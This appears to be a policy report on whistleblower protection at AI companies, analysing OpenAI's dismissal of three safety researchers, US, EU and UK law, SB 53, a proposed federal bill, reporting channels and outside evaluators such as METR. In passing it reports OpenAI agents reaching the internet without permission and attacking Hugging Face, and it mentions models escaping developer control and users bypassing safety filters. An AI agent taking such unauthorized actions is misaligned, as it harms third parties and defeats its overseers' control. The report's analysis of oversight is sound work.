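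Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that they had argued openly for more safety work, and that the company objected to how they handled information. Nobody has published evidence that any of them leaked a secret to The Information or anyone else, or that a manager wanted them gone because of their views. Outsiders do not know what the further breach of trust was, or whether other employees used Signal for work and kept their jobs. The second question is probably the most useful one for a court or regulator to ask. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI in a lawsuit of having a culture that puts growth before safety, but even if a judge agrees, that would not explain why the company dismissed these three people.

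By late November one of the researchers' fears had proved at least partly wrong. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will have access to unreleased models, source code and OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this still falls short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic, which had offered outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements make it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the three to get rid of METR. But OpenAI signed them after six weeks of criticism, so they are weak evidence of what managers intended in September.

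#### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals and OpenAI's security incidents. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

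The lawmakers objected that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside safety group. That account has not been established. The researchers deny sharing anything confidential, and OpenAI says the mishandling went beyond contact with that group. The researchers also may not have been whistleblowers. Near and Miceli's definition requires disclosing a practice one considers illegitimate, but much of what the researchers did was argue for a different policy. Firing someone for that could still be retaliation in the ordinary sense, but fewer laws would forbid it.

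Neither OpenAI nor Congressman Greg Casar appears to have published a reply by early December, though the company may have answered privately. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, but in September his office complained that both OpenAI and Anthropic had been unwilling to provide information that members of Congress requested. Twenty members of the minority party cannot compel a company to answer, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the investigation file, which would probably settle more than further public statements.

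### What a researcher stands to lose

The dispute matters most for colleagues who still work at AI companies and have to decide whether to raise a concern themselves. A simple calculation shows what they might be weighing. Let *p* be the additional chance of dismissal if a researcher speaks up, *E* the value of the unvested shares she would forfeit, and *W* her other losses, such as pay while she looks for work. Her expected loss is:

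*p* × (*E* + *W*)

Nobody has measured *p* at an AI company. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked in 2024 at nearly $2 million. Unvested holdings could be smaller or much larger than that. The table assumes that *W* is $500,000.

| Added chance of dismissal | $1 million unvested | $3 million unvested | $10 million unvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15,000 | $35,000 | $105,000 |
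| 5% | $75,000 | $175,000 | $525,000 |
| 20% | $300,000 | $700,000 | $2,100,000 |

*W* could be close to zero for a famous researcher whom every competitor wants to hire, or far more than $500,000 for someone the industry shuns. Beri and Baker note that AI is a tight-knit field, where speaking out may have serious social consequences. The figures also leave out risk aversion, which would make the threat a stronger deterrent.

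A researcher cannot look up *p*, so she has to estimate it from what happens to people she knows. Suppose she has $3 million in unvested shares and knows of 40 colleagues who have raised serious concerns, one of whom lost his job for it. She might put her own risk at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which makes her expected loss $87,500. If the company then dismisses another colleague who has just spoken up, the count becomes two dismissals among 41 people, which raises her estimate to 4.9% and her expected loss to about $171,000. If the company had instead dismissed three such colleagues at once, she would count four among 43, and her expected loss would be about $326,000.

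Suppose that her colleagues make the same estimate and have the same amount at stake, but differ in how much they would give up to raise a concern. If the most they would give up is spread evenly between nothing and $400,000, then 78% of them would speak up before the new dismissals, 57% after one dismissal, and 19% after three. The share falls even though the company has threatened none of them and may not know what worries them.

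Staff may doubt that their colleagues were dismissed for speaking out. If the researcher thinks there is an even chance that each of the three was, she might count them as one and a half cases. Her estimate would then be 5.8% and her expected loss about $203,000, and 49% of her colleagues would still speak out. So even if a company had legitimate reasons for all three dismissals, they could silence more than a third of the people who would otherwise have raised a concern.

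There is some evidence of such an effect at OpenAI, though mostly from the three researchers. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals, which might reflect fear or only mean that they did not know the facts.

A company can make a dismissal less of a deterrent to other staff by explaining precisely what the employee did. If OpenAI had said that it dismissed someone for sending a named document to a person who had no right to see it, colleagues who would never do that could have left their estimate of *p* almost unchanged. But "mishandled sensitive information" could describe many things that safety researchers do in an ordinary week, so a cautious researcher may stop calling METR altogether.

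## What the law protects

A researcher has less to fear from reporting a danger if a court would make the company reinstate or compensate her. American law often allows these remedies when she reports a crime or a breach of regulations. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that the law gives much less protection to someone who reports a danger that no law forbids, and many of the risks that worried them were of this kind.

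Consider again the researcher whose managers released a model after it failed an internal test of whether it would help someone attack a power grid. Suppose she works in California and the release was legal. The company's published safety plan let managers accept the risk, and nobody told customers or investors that the model had passed. She reports the failed test to a government official, and the company fires her for it. Whether she has a legal claim depends on which statute she can use.

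### Existing American law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. An employee is protected if she reasonably believes that this has happened, even if she is wrong. She may tell a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor or someone in the company with authority to investigate. If the company punishes her, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and she can go to a federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. The court can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, with interest, and her legal costs. She cannot waive these rights by contract.

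Small gaps in a legal definition can leave many people unprotected. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, report that by 2010 the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of the dismissed complaints came from employees of private subsidiaries of listed companies. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that it also covers contractors' staff.

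The Supreme Court made these cases easier to win in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). The bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, an analyst, in 2012 after he told his manager that colleagues were pressing him to skew his research to suit the bank's traders. An appeals court held that he had to prove UBS meant to retaliate, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then loses unless it shows, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

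No court has set a percentage for "clear and convincing", but suppose it means 75% certainty. Jurors accept that the researcher's report contributed to her dismissal, but think there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for copying files. The company loses because 60% is below 75%. If she had to prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't made the report, she would lose on the same evidence. The rule helps employees most when managers had mixed motives. It also gives the company a reason to produce records of how it treated other people who copied files.

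Cases under this rule can still take many years. In 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's jury award of about $900,000 for a second time because of how the trial judge had explained "contributing factor". It ordered a new trial, 13 years after UBS dismissed him.

Anthropic's staff gained Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI was still private when it dismissed the three safety researchers in the autumn. A listing also gives employees more statements that they might reasonably report as false, because a listed company must describe its main risks to investors in a prospectus and then in regular reports.

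The power-grid researcher would still lose under Sarbanes-Oxley, even at a listed company, because she reported a danger to the public and nobody had deceived investors. If the company had promised in its prospectus not to sell any model that failed such a test, she could have reported that promise as misleading and would probably have a claim. A careful lawyer would therefore advise her to present her warning about public safety as a warning about investors' money. The SEC, which has no particular expertise in power grids, might then handle it.

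The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also protects people at private companies who report possible securities violations to the SEC, since private companies can defraud the people who buy their shares too. It offers double back pay, and an employee usually has six years to sue. However, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that she must have gone to the SEC before the company punished her. An employee who tells her manager first, as most company policies ask, has no claim under Dodd-Frank if he fires her before she reports to the SEC. The power-grid researcher has no claim either, because she has no securities violation to report.

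Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. It protects those who report to a public agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to correct the problem, if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a breach of federal, state or local law. It also protects anyone who refuses to take part in an illegal act. The burden of proof works as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley. The researcher's claim would fail under this law too, because the release was legal.

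In practice, an employee might not be sure that a reckless release was legal. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and if careless testing of agents can break those laws, perhaps a reckless release can too. She could argue that she reasonably believed the release was illegal, but she would find out whether a judge agreed only after losing her job.

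Two less familiar laws might help her. One is New York's labour law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, but New York also protects reports of practices that an employee reasonably believes pose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. She would probably have a claim if she worked in the company's New York office.

The other law covers employees of federal contractors. According to The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026), Congress first extended this protection from defence contracts to all government contracts as a trial and later made it permanent. The law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not illegal. If the researcher's company sells its models to a federal agency, and she reported the danger to a member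 of Congress or the agency's inspector general, she may already have a claim. A court might require a connection between the danger and the contract, and nobody appears to have tested this with an AI company.

### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, contains whistleblower rules. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create the first federal whistleblower rules written for AI. Both cover reports of some dangers even when no law has been broken. They differ mainly in whom they protect and how serious the danger must be.

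| | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk"; a breach of SB 53's duties on developers | A breach of federal law connected with AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI |
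| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A regulator or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate or act |
| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from the company | The same |
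| Remedies | A civil action, temporary court orders and lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs |
| Waivers | The company may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report | No contract can waive the rights, and the company cannot insist on arbitration first |

SB 53 makes some dangerous releases illegal. It now requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish and forbids them to make materially false statements about how they carry out those plans. If the researcher's managers had ignored their plan, the release would have been illegal and she could have reported it safely.

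Since the plan allowed the release, she must instead show that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, which Sayidali and colleagues consider too high. An attack on a power grid could easily exceed that. But the law also requires that the model give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Helping a human attacker break into a grid does not seem to qualify. The researcher would probably lose, although a colleague who warned that the model might attack the grid by itself could win.

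The definition of a covered employee clearly includes a safety researcher, but it may not include an engineer on the training team who sees the same test result. The engineer would then have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a breach of the law.

The federal bill would protect the power-grid researcher better, because it sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit how the harm comes about. But she would have to argue that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want to delete this phrase. They write that no other federal whistleblower law contains it, and that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, as proof that its employee had nothing to report. For example, the researcher's company might say it had added a filter to block questions about power grids.

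Gitau and colleagues are right that the phrase leaves room for this defence, but they overstate how much she would have to prove. The bill covers conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she would need good grounds for thinking the filter inadequate, such as having bypassed it herself, but would not have to convince a court that it was. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as good faith, which is slightly too generous, because a sincere belief without reasonable grounds would not qualify.

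The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal civil servants, and courts have already applied it. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to patrol safely, and the government dismissed her. The federal appeals court that hears such cases told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. It ruled for her in 2010, and she returned to her job the next year. A report that an AI model had failed a safety test on attacking power grids would probably meet these criteria. A researcher who warned only that more capable AI might one day kill everyone would probably not meet the criteria for likelihood and timing, however bad the harm.

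Under the bill, an employee may have only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, because the bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation safety law with that deadline. Legal commentators describe the bill as giving her six years to make a claim, but the six years apply to lawsuits, and she can sue only after she has complained to the department and waited 180 days for a decision. Unless Congress or a court clarifies this, a researcher who spends four months looking for a lawyer might lose her right to make a claim.

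She might also win and still not recover most of what she lost. Suppose she earned $400,000 a year, was out of work for a year and forfeited $3 million in unvested shares. Double back pay would bring her $800,000 plus interest. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, and want the bill to mention it explicitly. The bill also contains no fine for retaliation, and they want to add one of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be $200 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

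The bill seems to protect staff of outside evaluators only partly. Gitau and colleagues argue that it leaves out a researcher at an organisation like METR, who works for neither the AI company nor, in the usual sense, a contractor it pays. But nothing in the bill requires the violation to be her own employer's, so it would apparently stop METR from dismissing her for reporting OpenAI to Congress. It would not stop OpenAI from ending METR's access, which is a more serious threat to an evaluator.

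Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people staff may report to. If one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had told METR he was worried about a grave and specific danger, neither would have protected that conversation. He would have had to tell a manager or an official first.

### The federal bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, with three sponsors from each party. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to support the bill to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, has backed the House version.

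Grassley has since tried two ways to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The bill then stalled for unrelated reasons. The Senate needs 60 votes to open debate, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to do so failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, when Democrats objected to the war powers Trump had used against Iran and to the bill's cost.

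In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The attempt evidently failed, since Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November.

The protections could still pass as part of another bill. House and Senate negotiators can add clauses to the final defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December members of both parties were trying to attach export controls on chips. There was no public sign that negotiators had added the whistleblower amendment. Obernolte's AI package originally contained its own whistleblower protections, and Saxena reports that he said in September that its parts could be recombined for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new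 Congress meets in January will expire. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and Democrats will control the committee.

### European law

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires every member state to protect people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues who help them. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act.

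If the researcher worked in her company's Dublin office, she would have to reasonably believe that the release broke the Act for the directive to protect her. A breach of the Act is easier to find than a breach of American law, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. Releasing a model that had failed a test for such risks, with only a weak filter, might well break this duty. The directive also treats conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule while obeying its letter.

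She could report to her company or directly to an authority. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions. Her colleagues in San Francisco can use it too. But because the directive works through the national laws of member states, it would hardly protect them if their employer dismissed them in California, so their main protection is anonymity.

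The burden of proof favours the employee even more than it does under *Murray*. Once the researcher shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the company has to justify what it did. She does not have to show that the report contributed to the harm. She also cannot sign these rights away.

The directive can protect someone who goes to the newspapers, but only under strict conditions. Normally she must first have reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. She may also do so if an authority would probably not deal with the breach effectively, perhaps because it is colluding with the company or someone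 may destroy the evidence. The letter's signatories feared irreversible harm above all, so the exception for imminent or manifest danger could matter a great deal, but a researcher relying on it would be guessing how a judge might later read "imminent".

The main American statutes do not protect private employees who disclose concerns to the public. Two auditors at Boeing told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak financial controls. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because newspapers are not on the law's list of recipients. The federal AI bill has a similar list. Chambers could speak to the Washington Post because the civil servants' law protects most disclosures to the public, and Gitau and colleagues want to add a limited right to public disclosure to the AI bill.

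Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where EU law no longer applies. British law protects a worker who reports a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody is breaking the law. The conditions are stricter for reports to anyone other than the employer. The power-grid researcher would probably have a better claim in London than in San Francisco if she told her managers first.

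### Paying people who report

Legal protection at best returns an employee to where she started, usually after years in court, while a reward could leave her better off. The SEC pays awards of 10 to 30% only for reports of securities violations, and SB 53, the directive and the federal AI bill offer no rewards.

The evidence on whether rewards work is mixed. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where rewards are common, than in other industries. This supports the case for rewards, but healthcare differs in many other ways too.

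The legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested incentives more directly in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), a series of survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees. They described misconduct at a company and compared how willing people were to report it when the law offered a reward, protected them from retaliation, required them to report or penalized them for staying silent. Money added little when people found the misconduct seriously wrong, and in some cases a reward made them less willing to report. A large reward made more difference when the misconduct troubled them less. One explanation is that payment turns a moral act into a transaction, which puts people off unless the payment is large.

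The respondents were judging imaginary employers, and people may misjudge what they would do with a real job at stake. But their answers fit the healthcare figures reasonably well, since false billing probably disturbs staff less than a threat to life, and the awards for reporting it can be very large. A researcher who believes a model could kill many people already has a strong motive to speak. She may need protection from ruin more than a bonus, and a modest reward would let her employer call her greedy.

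A whistleblower promised 30% of any fine would receive nothing if the release was legal, because there would be no fine. Even an illegal release might earn them little. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and the SEC pays whistleblowers only when penalties exceed $1 million, so a single violation would earn them nothing if California copied the SEC's programme.

Suppose California paid 30% of the penalty anyway, and the researcher thought there was a 20% chance that her report would lead to the maximum penalty of $1 million. Her expected reward would be 0.2 × 0.3 × $1 million = $60,000. If speaking up added 5 percentage points to her risk of dismissal, and dismissal would cost her $3.5 million in shares and other losses, her expected loss would be $175,000. The penalty would have to be about $2.9 million for her expected reward to match that loss.

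European fines are large enough that a share of one could change this calculation, but the Commission does not offer whistleblowers a share. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales. For a company with $20 billion in sales, that would be $600 million, and a tenth of it would be $60 million.

A government could instead pay employees a fixed sum for warning about dangers that break no law, but an official would have to judge which warnings deserved it, perhaps years before anyone knew whether they were right. Making the company compensate employees fully for lost shares is simpler. The sum depends on the harm the company did to the employee, and nobody profits from exaggerating a danger.

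### Objections to stronger protection

Broader protection might produce too many reports. AI companies employ many people who worry about the technology, and if the law protected reports of any danger they perceived, a regulator might spend its time on vague fears and miss serious warnings. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work might also file a report to make herself harder to dismiss.

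The federal bill guards against vague reports reasonably well, because the danger must be substantial and specific and the employee needs reasonable grounds. It also offers no reward for reporting. Reports filed to avoid dismissal are harder to prevent, since the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Good personnel records should usually provide that evidence if her work was poor and the company had said so before she complained.

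One of the amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose would make this problem worse. They want courts to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report. But safety researchers raise concerns so often that some would always be within 90 days of a report, and the company would be at a disadvantage from the start in every dispute with them. Limiting the presumption to reports made to outside authorities, which are much rarer, would avoid most of this difficulty.

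Companies also object that whistleblower laws put trade secrets at risk. The laws discussed here mostly protect reports to officials and managers, who have no reason to pass a training method to a competitor. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer.

That immunity covers only disclosures made to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it has the same gap as older whistleblower statutes. The federal AI bill might protect the power-grid researcher's job, but she could still be sued for handing over the prompts used in the failed test. The bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information, and a company could argue that taking the prompts was unlawful. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to the dangers that the bill covers. In Europe, the directive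 already does something similar for breaches of the AI Act by treating a properly made report as a lawful use of a trade secret.

A more serious objection concerns national security. The federal bill would let an employee tell any member of Congress how a model helps someone attack a power grid. Those details could be dangerous if they leaked, and the member's office may have no secure way to store them. Some AI work for the military is also classified. The bill covers only lawful acts, so it would probably not protect anyone who illegally disclosed classified information, but unclassified test results can be dangerous too.

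But reporting can also improve security. The bill expressly protects employees who report that someone could steal an advanced model, a warning similar to the one Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent to members of OpenAI's board. If the company ignores such a warning, an official who hears it may be able to act before a foreign government takes the model. Congress could reduce the risk by naming one agency with secure systems to receive the most sensitive files, and still let employees tell any member of Congress, in general terms, that the danger exists.

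## Company reporting channels and outside evaluators

An employee who is worried about a model will usually tell someone at the company before she calls a regulator. OpenAI's policy encourages this by asking staff to raise concerns "through normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible". That works if her manager is willing to listen, but she needs a formal channel if he is part of the problem or has listened and done nothing.

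The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted an anonymous process that reached the board, regulators and an independent organisation. A channel that staff can rely on needs at least five things:

1. Anonymity that the company cannot undo, even if a senior manager badly wants to know who complained.
2. A recipient who does not answer to the managers concerned.
3. A duty to reply by a fixed date and to say what the company has done.
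4. A route onward, to the board and then to an outside authority, if nothing happens.
5. Published statistics on how many reports arrive, how long they take and how many lead to a change.

Without the statistics, an employee cannot judge beforehand whether a report is likely to achieve anything. The American civil servants surveyed in 1981 cared more about that than about protection from retaliation.

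### One report from start to finish

Suppose a safety researcher learns that her managers cut testing from a month to a week, although the company's published safety plan promised a month. To report this internally, she first has to find the company's reporting channel and believe that it covers her concern. If the company describes it as a hotline for misconduct, she may assume it is meant for reporting harassment and false expense claims.

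She then has to write the report without revealing who she is. Companies often rent a hotline from an outside firm, which passes on the text but not her name, and she can use her own phone. But the more evidence she includes, the easier she is to identify from what she knows. If only five people knew about the shortened test, the company can narrow its search to those five, and if she mentions a meeting that only two of them attended, it can narrow the search to those two.

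Next, somebody at the company opens the report and decides what kind of problem it is. A company lawyer might see it mainly as a legal risk to the company, or might close the case as a disagreement about strategy. Transformer criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for routing reports through the legal team that would also defend the company against the employee. A committee of independent directors would have less reason to suppress the report, provided its own staff opened it.

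When an employee reports a concern, the investigator will probably need test logs, and the managers the employee has accused may control them. The investigator may also need to ask the employee questions, which is possible with a two-way anonymous messaging system but not with an anonymous letter or voicemail.

Even a well-founded report achieves little if nobody with authority over the release sees it until the model is on sale. If the company says only that it has "looked into the matter", the employee who made the report can't tell whether it has fixed the problem or ignored it. She then needs to know whom to approach next and whether the law will protect her when she does.

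### What the law and the companies provide

California's SB 53 sets a minimum by requiring the largest frontier developers to run a process through which covered employees can make protected reports anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

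This is an improvement on a hotline with no deadlines, but it would be slow in an emergency. OpenAI staff first noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. An employee who reported the problem on the first day would have received one monthly update before the attack, and the directors might not have seen the report until September. SB 53 also lets the company choose who receives and investigates reports, so a close colleague of an accused manager could do both.

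The Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed whistleblowing policies at eight companies for the November 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic had no public policy at the time, but it told the institute that it planned to share more and that its private policy protected external reporting. In the institute's survey, OpenAI pointed to its public policy, and xAI said it had an unpublished one. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer, and Meta was not among the five companies whose answers the institute presented. In a July 2025 survey, xAI had said its policy applied only to its own employees. If that is still true, the policy excludes the contractors who often help train and test models.

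OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies since then. In January 2026 OpenAI released a longer version of its policy, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, called the most comprehensive at any frontier company. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version with outside experts and given its findings to OpenAI's leadership (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). The praise is credible, but few companies have published a policy to compare with OpenAI's. After Anthropic released its policy, AIWI found that four of six major AI companies still had not published one.

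Anthropic describes three internal channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel. The anonymous channel covers only breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's plan for managing severe risks. A researcher who thinks the policy is too weak would have to use the general forum or talk to her manager. Under the 2024 version, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, and Anthropic promised a way to reach board members if a report was about him.

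The table compares these arrangements with the five requirements. The five companies below the first row must also meet SB 53's minimum if they are large enough, and all of them probably are.

| | Anonymity | Independent recipient | Duty to reply | Route onward | Published statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 minimum | Required, but the company may run the system itself | Not required; directors see reports quarterly | Monthly update | State attorney general or a federal authority | None from companies |
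| OpenAI | Anonymous hotline | Legal team under the earlier policy | Separate procedures for misconduct and safety concerns | Outside authorities at any time, without telling the company | None found |
| Anthropic | Anonymous channel on an outside firm's platform | An executive under the 2024 version, or the board if he is accused | No public deadline found beyond SB 53's | Private policy protected external reports in 2025 | None found |
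| Google DeepMind | Google's general helpline | No public AI safety policy found | No public AI safety policy found | No public AI safety policy found | None found |
| Meta | General complaints system | No public AI safety policy found | No public AI safety policy found | No public AI safety policy found | None found |
| xAI | Policy not public in 2025 | Policy not public in 2025 | Policy not public in 2025 | Policy not public in 2025 | None found |

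Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can therefore learn more about their rights from SB 53 than from anything their employers have published. But the law may not help Google DeepMind's staff in London, because its whistleblower rules are part of California's labour law. Employees cannot compare a secret policy with a rival's, or ask a lawyer about it before they join, even if the policy is excellent.

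The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee of every listed company, which consists of independent directors, to accept anonymous complaints from staff about accounting. The rule covers Google's parent company, Meta and now Anthropic. An Anthropic accountant who doubts an entry in the books therefore has a legal right to report it anonymously to independent directors, but federal law gives no equivalent right to a colleague who doubts a safety test. Congress could extend the rule to safety complaints without creating a new institution.

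### Why more reports can be a good sign

The best evidence suggests that a high number of internal reports is a good sign, though executives may worry that publishing statistics would make a company with 200 reports look worse than one with 20. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting scholars Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained confidential records of more than a million reports by staff of American listed companies from NAVEX, a large provider of hotlines. They compared companies whose staff used the system a lot with those whose staff used it little, allowed for differences such as size, and looked at lawsuits and government fines in the following years.

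Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and fines, and paid less in settlements. A one-standard-deviation increase in reporting, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% lower settlement payments over three years.

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and what share of them staff report. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 10% of them, while another has 40 and its staff report 50%. The second company receives twice as many reports (20 against 10) although it has fewer than half as many problems. Its managers also hear about those 20 early enough to act, perhaps before anyone sues.

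Stubben and Welch could not show that the reports caused the better results. Well-run companies may encourage complaints and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and NAVEX profits from the idea that hotlines work. Many hotline complaints also concern disputes between colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how a company would handle a warning about a dangerous model. Still, the finding is a good reason not to judge AI companies by the raw number of reports, because a company could improve its score by discouraging them.

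It would be more useful to publish how many safety reports the company confirmed, how many led to a change, and what share of reporters gave their names. If that share rises each year, staff are probably becoming less afraid to report problems. If OpenAI disclosed that nobody used its safety channel in the summer of 2026, when its agents attacked another company, that would be far more alarming than many complaints.

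### Help from outside the company

An employee who does not trust the company's channel can ask for help elsewhere. AIWI helps insiders find legal support and put questions anonymously to independent experts, such as whether a test result is as worrying as it looks. Insiders can often ask these questions without revealing anything confidential. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that works in the United States and Europe, supports whistleblowers in several industries with lawyers, psychological care, advice on dealing with the press and, in serious cases, help with their physical safety. Another nonprofit, Psst, lets people deposit information in an encrypted "digital safe", where its lawyers can look for deposits from others who have noticed the same problem. This helps people who would speak up if they knew they were not alone.

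These groups have an interest in employees going public. They exist because they think insiders should speak, and successful cases help them raise money, while a problem quietly resolved with a manager brings them no publicity. AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish their policies, arguing that nobody can otherwise tell whether internal systems work. That argument is sound whatever the group's motives, and OpenAI's revised policy suggests that such pressure can work. But an employee deciding whether to risk her career should also talk to a lawyer whose duty is to her alone.

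An employee should probably talk to a lawyer before giving a file to a nonprofit, because the federal immunity from trade-secret claims does not cover that disclosure.

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of AI staff on whether they know about their employer's reporting channel or would trust it. SB 53 will eventually provide a little evidence, because from 2027 California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports he has reviewed from covered employees. The summary will not include reports that stay inside the company.

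### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Evaluators from an independent organisation could find a problem in a company's records without anyone having to report it. They could also be useful people for employees to report concerns to, since they understand the technology and may already work in the same building.

Until recently, most outside evaluators had little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote that external evaluators often have limited information, time and access to models, which makes their conclusions less certain. Companies could also control what evaluators published. When METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, evaluated an OpenAI model in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the resulting post.

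On 15 October Anthropic announced a much more generous arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic has started giving a METR team "employee-like access", so that evaluators can understand its systems nearly as well as the company does. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

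Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

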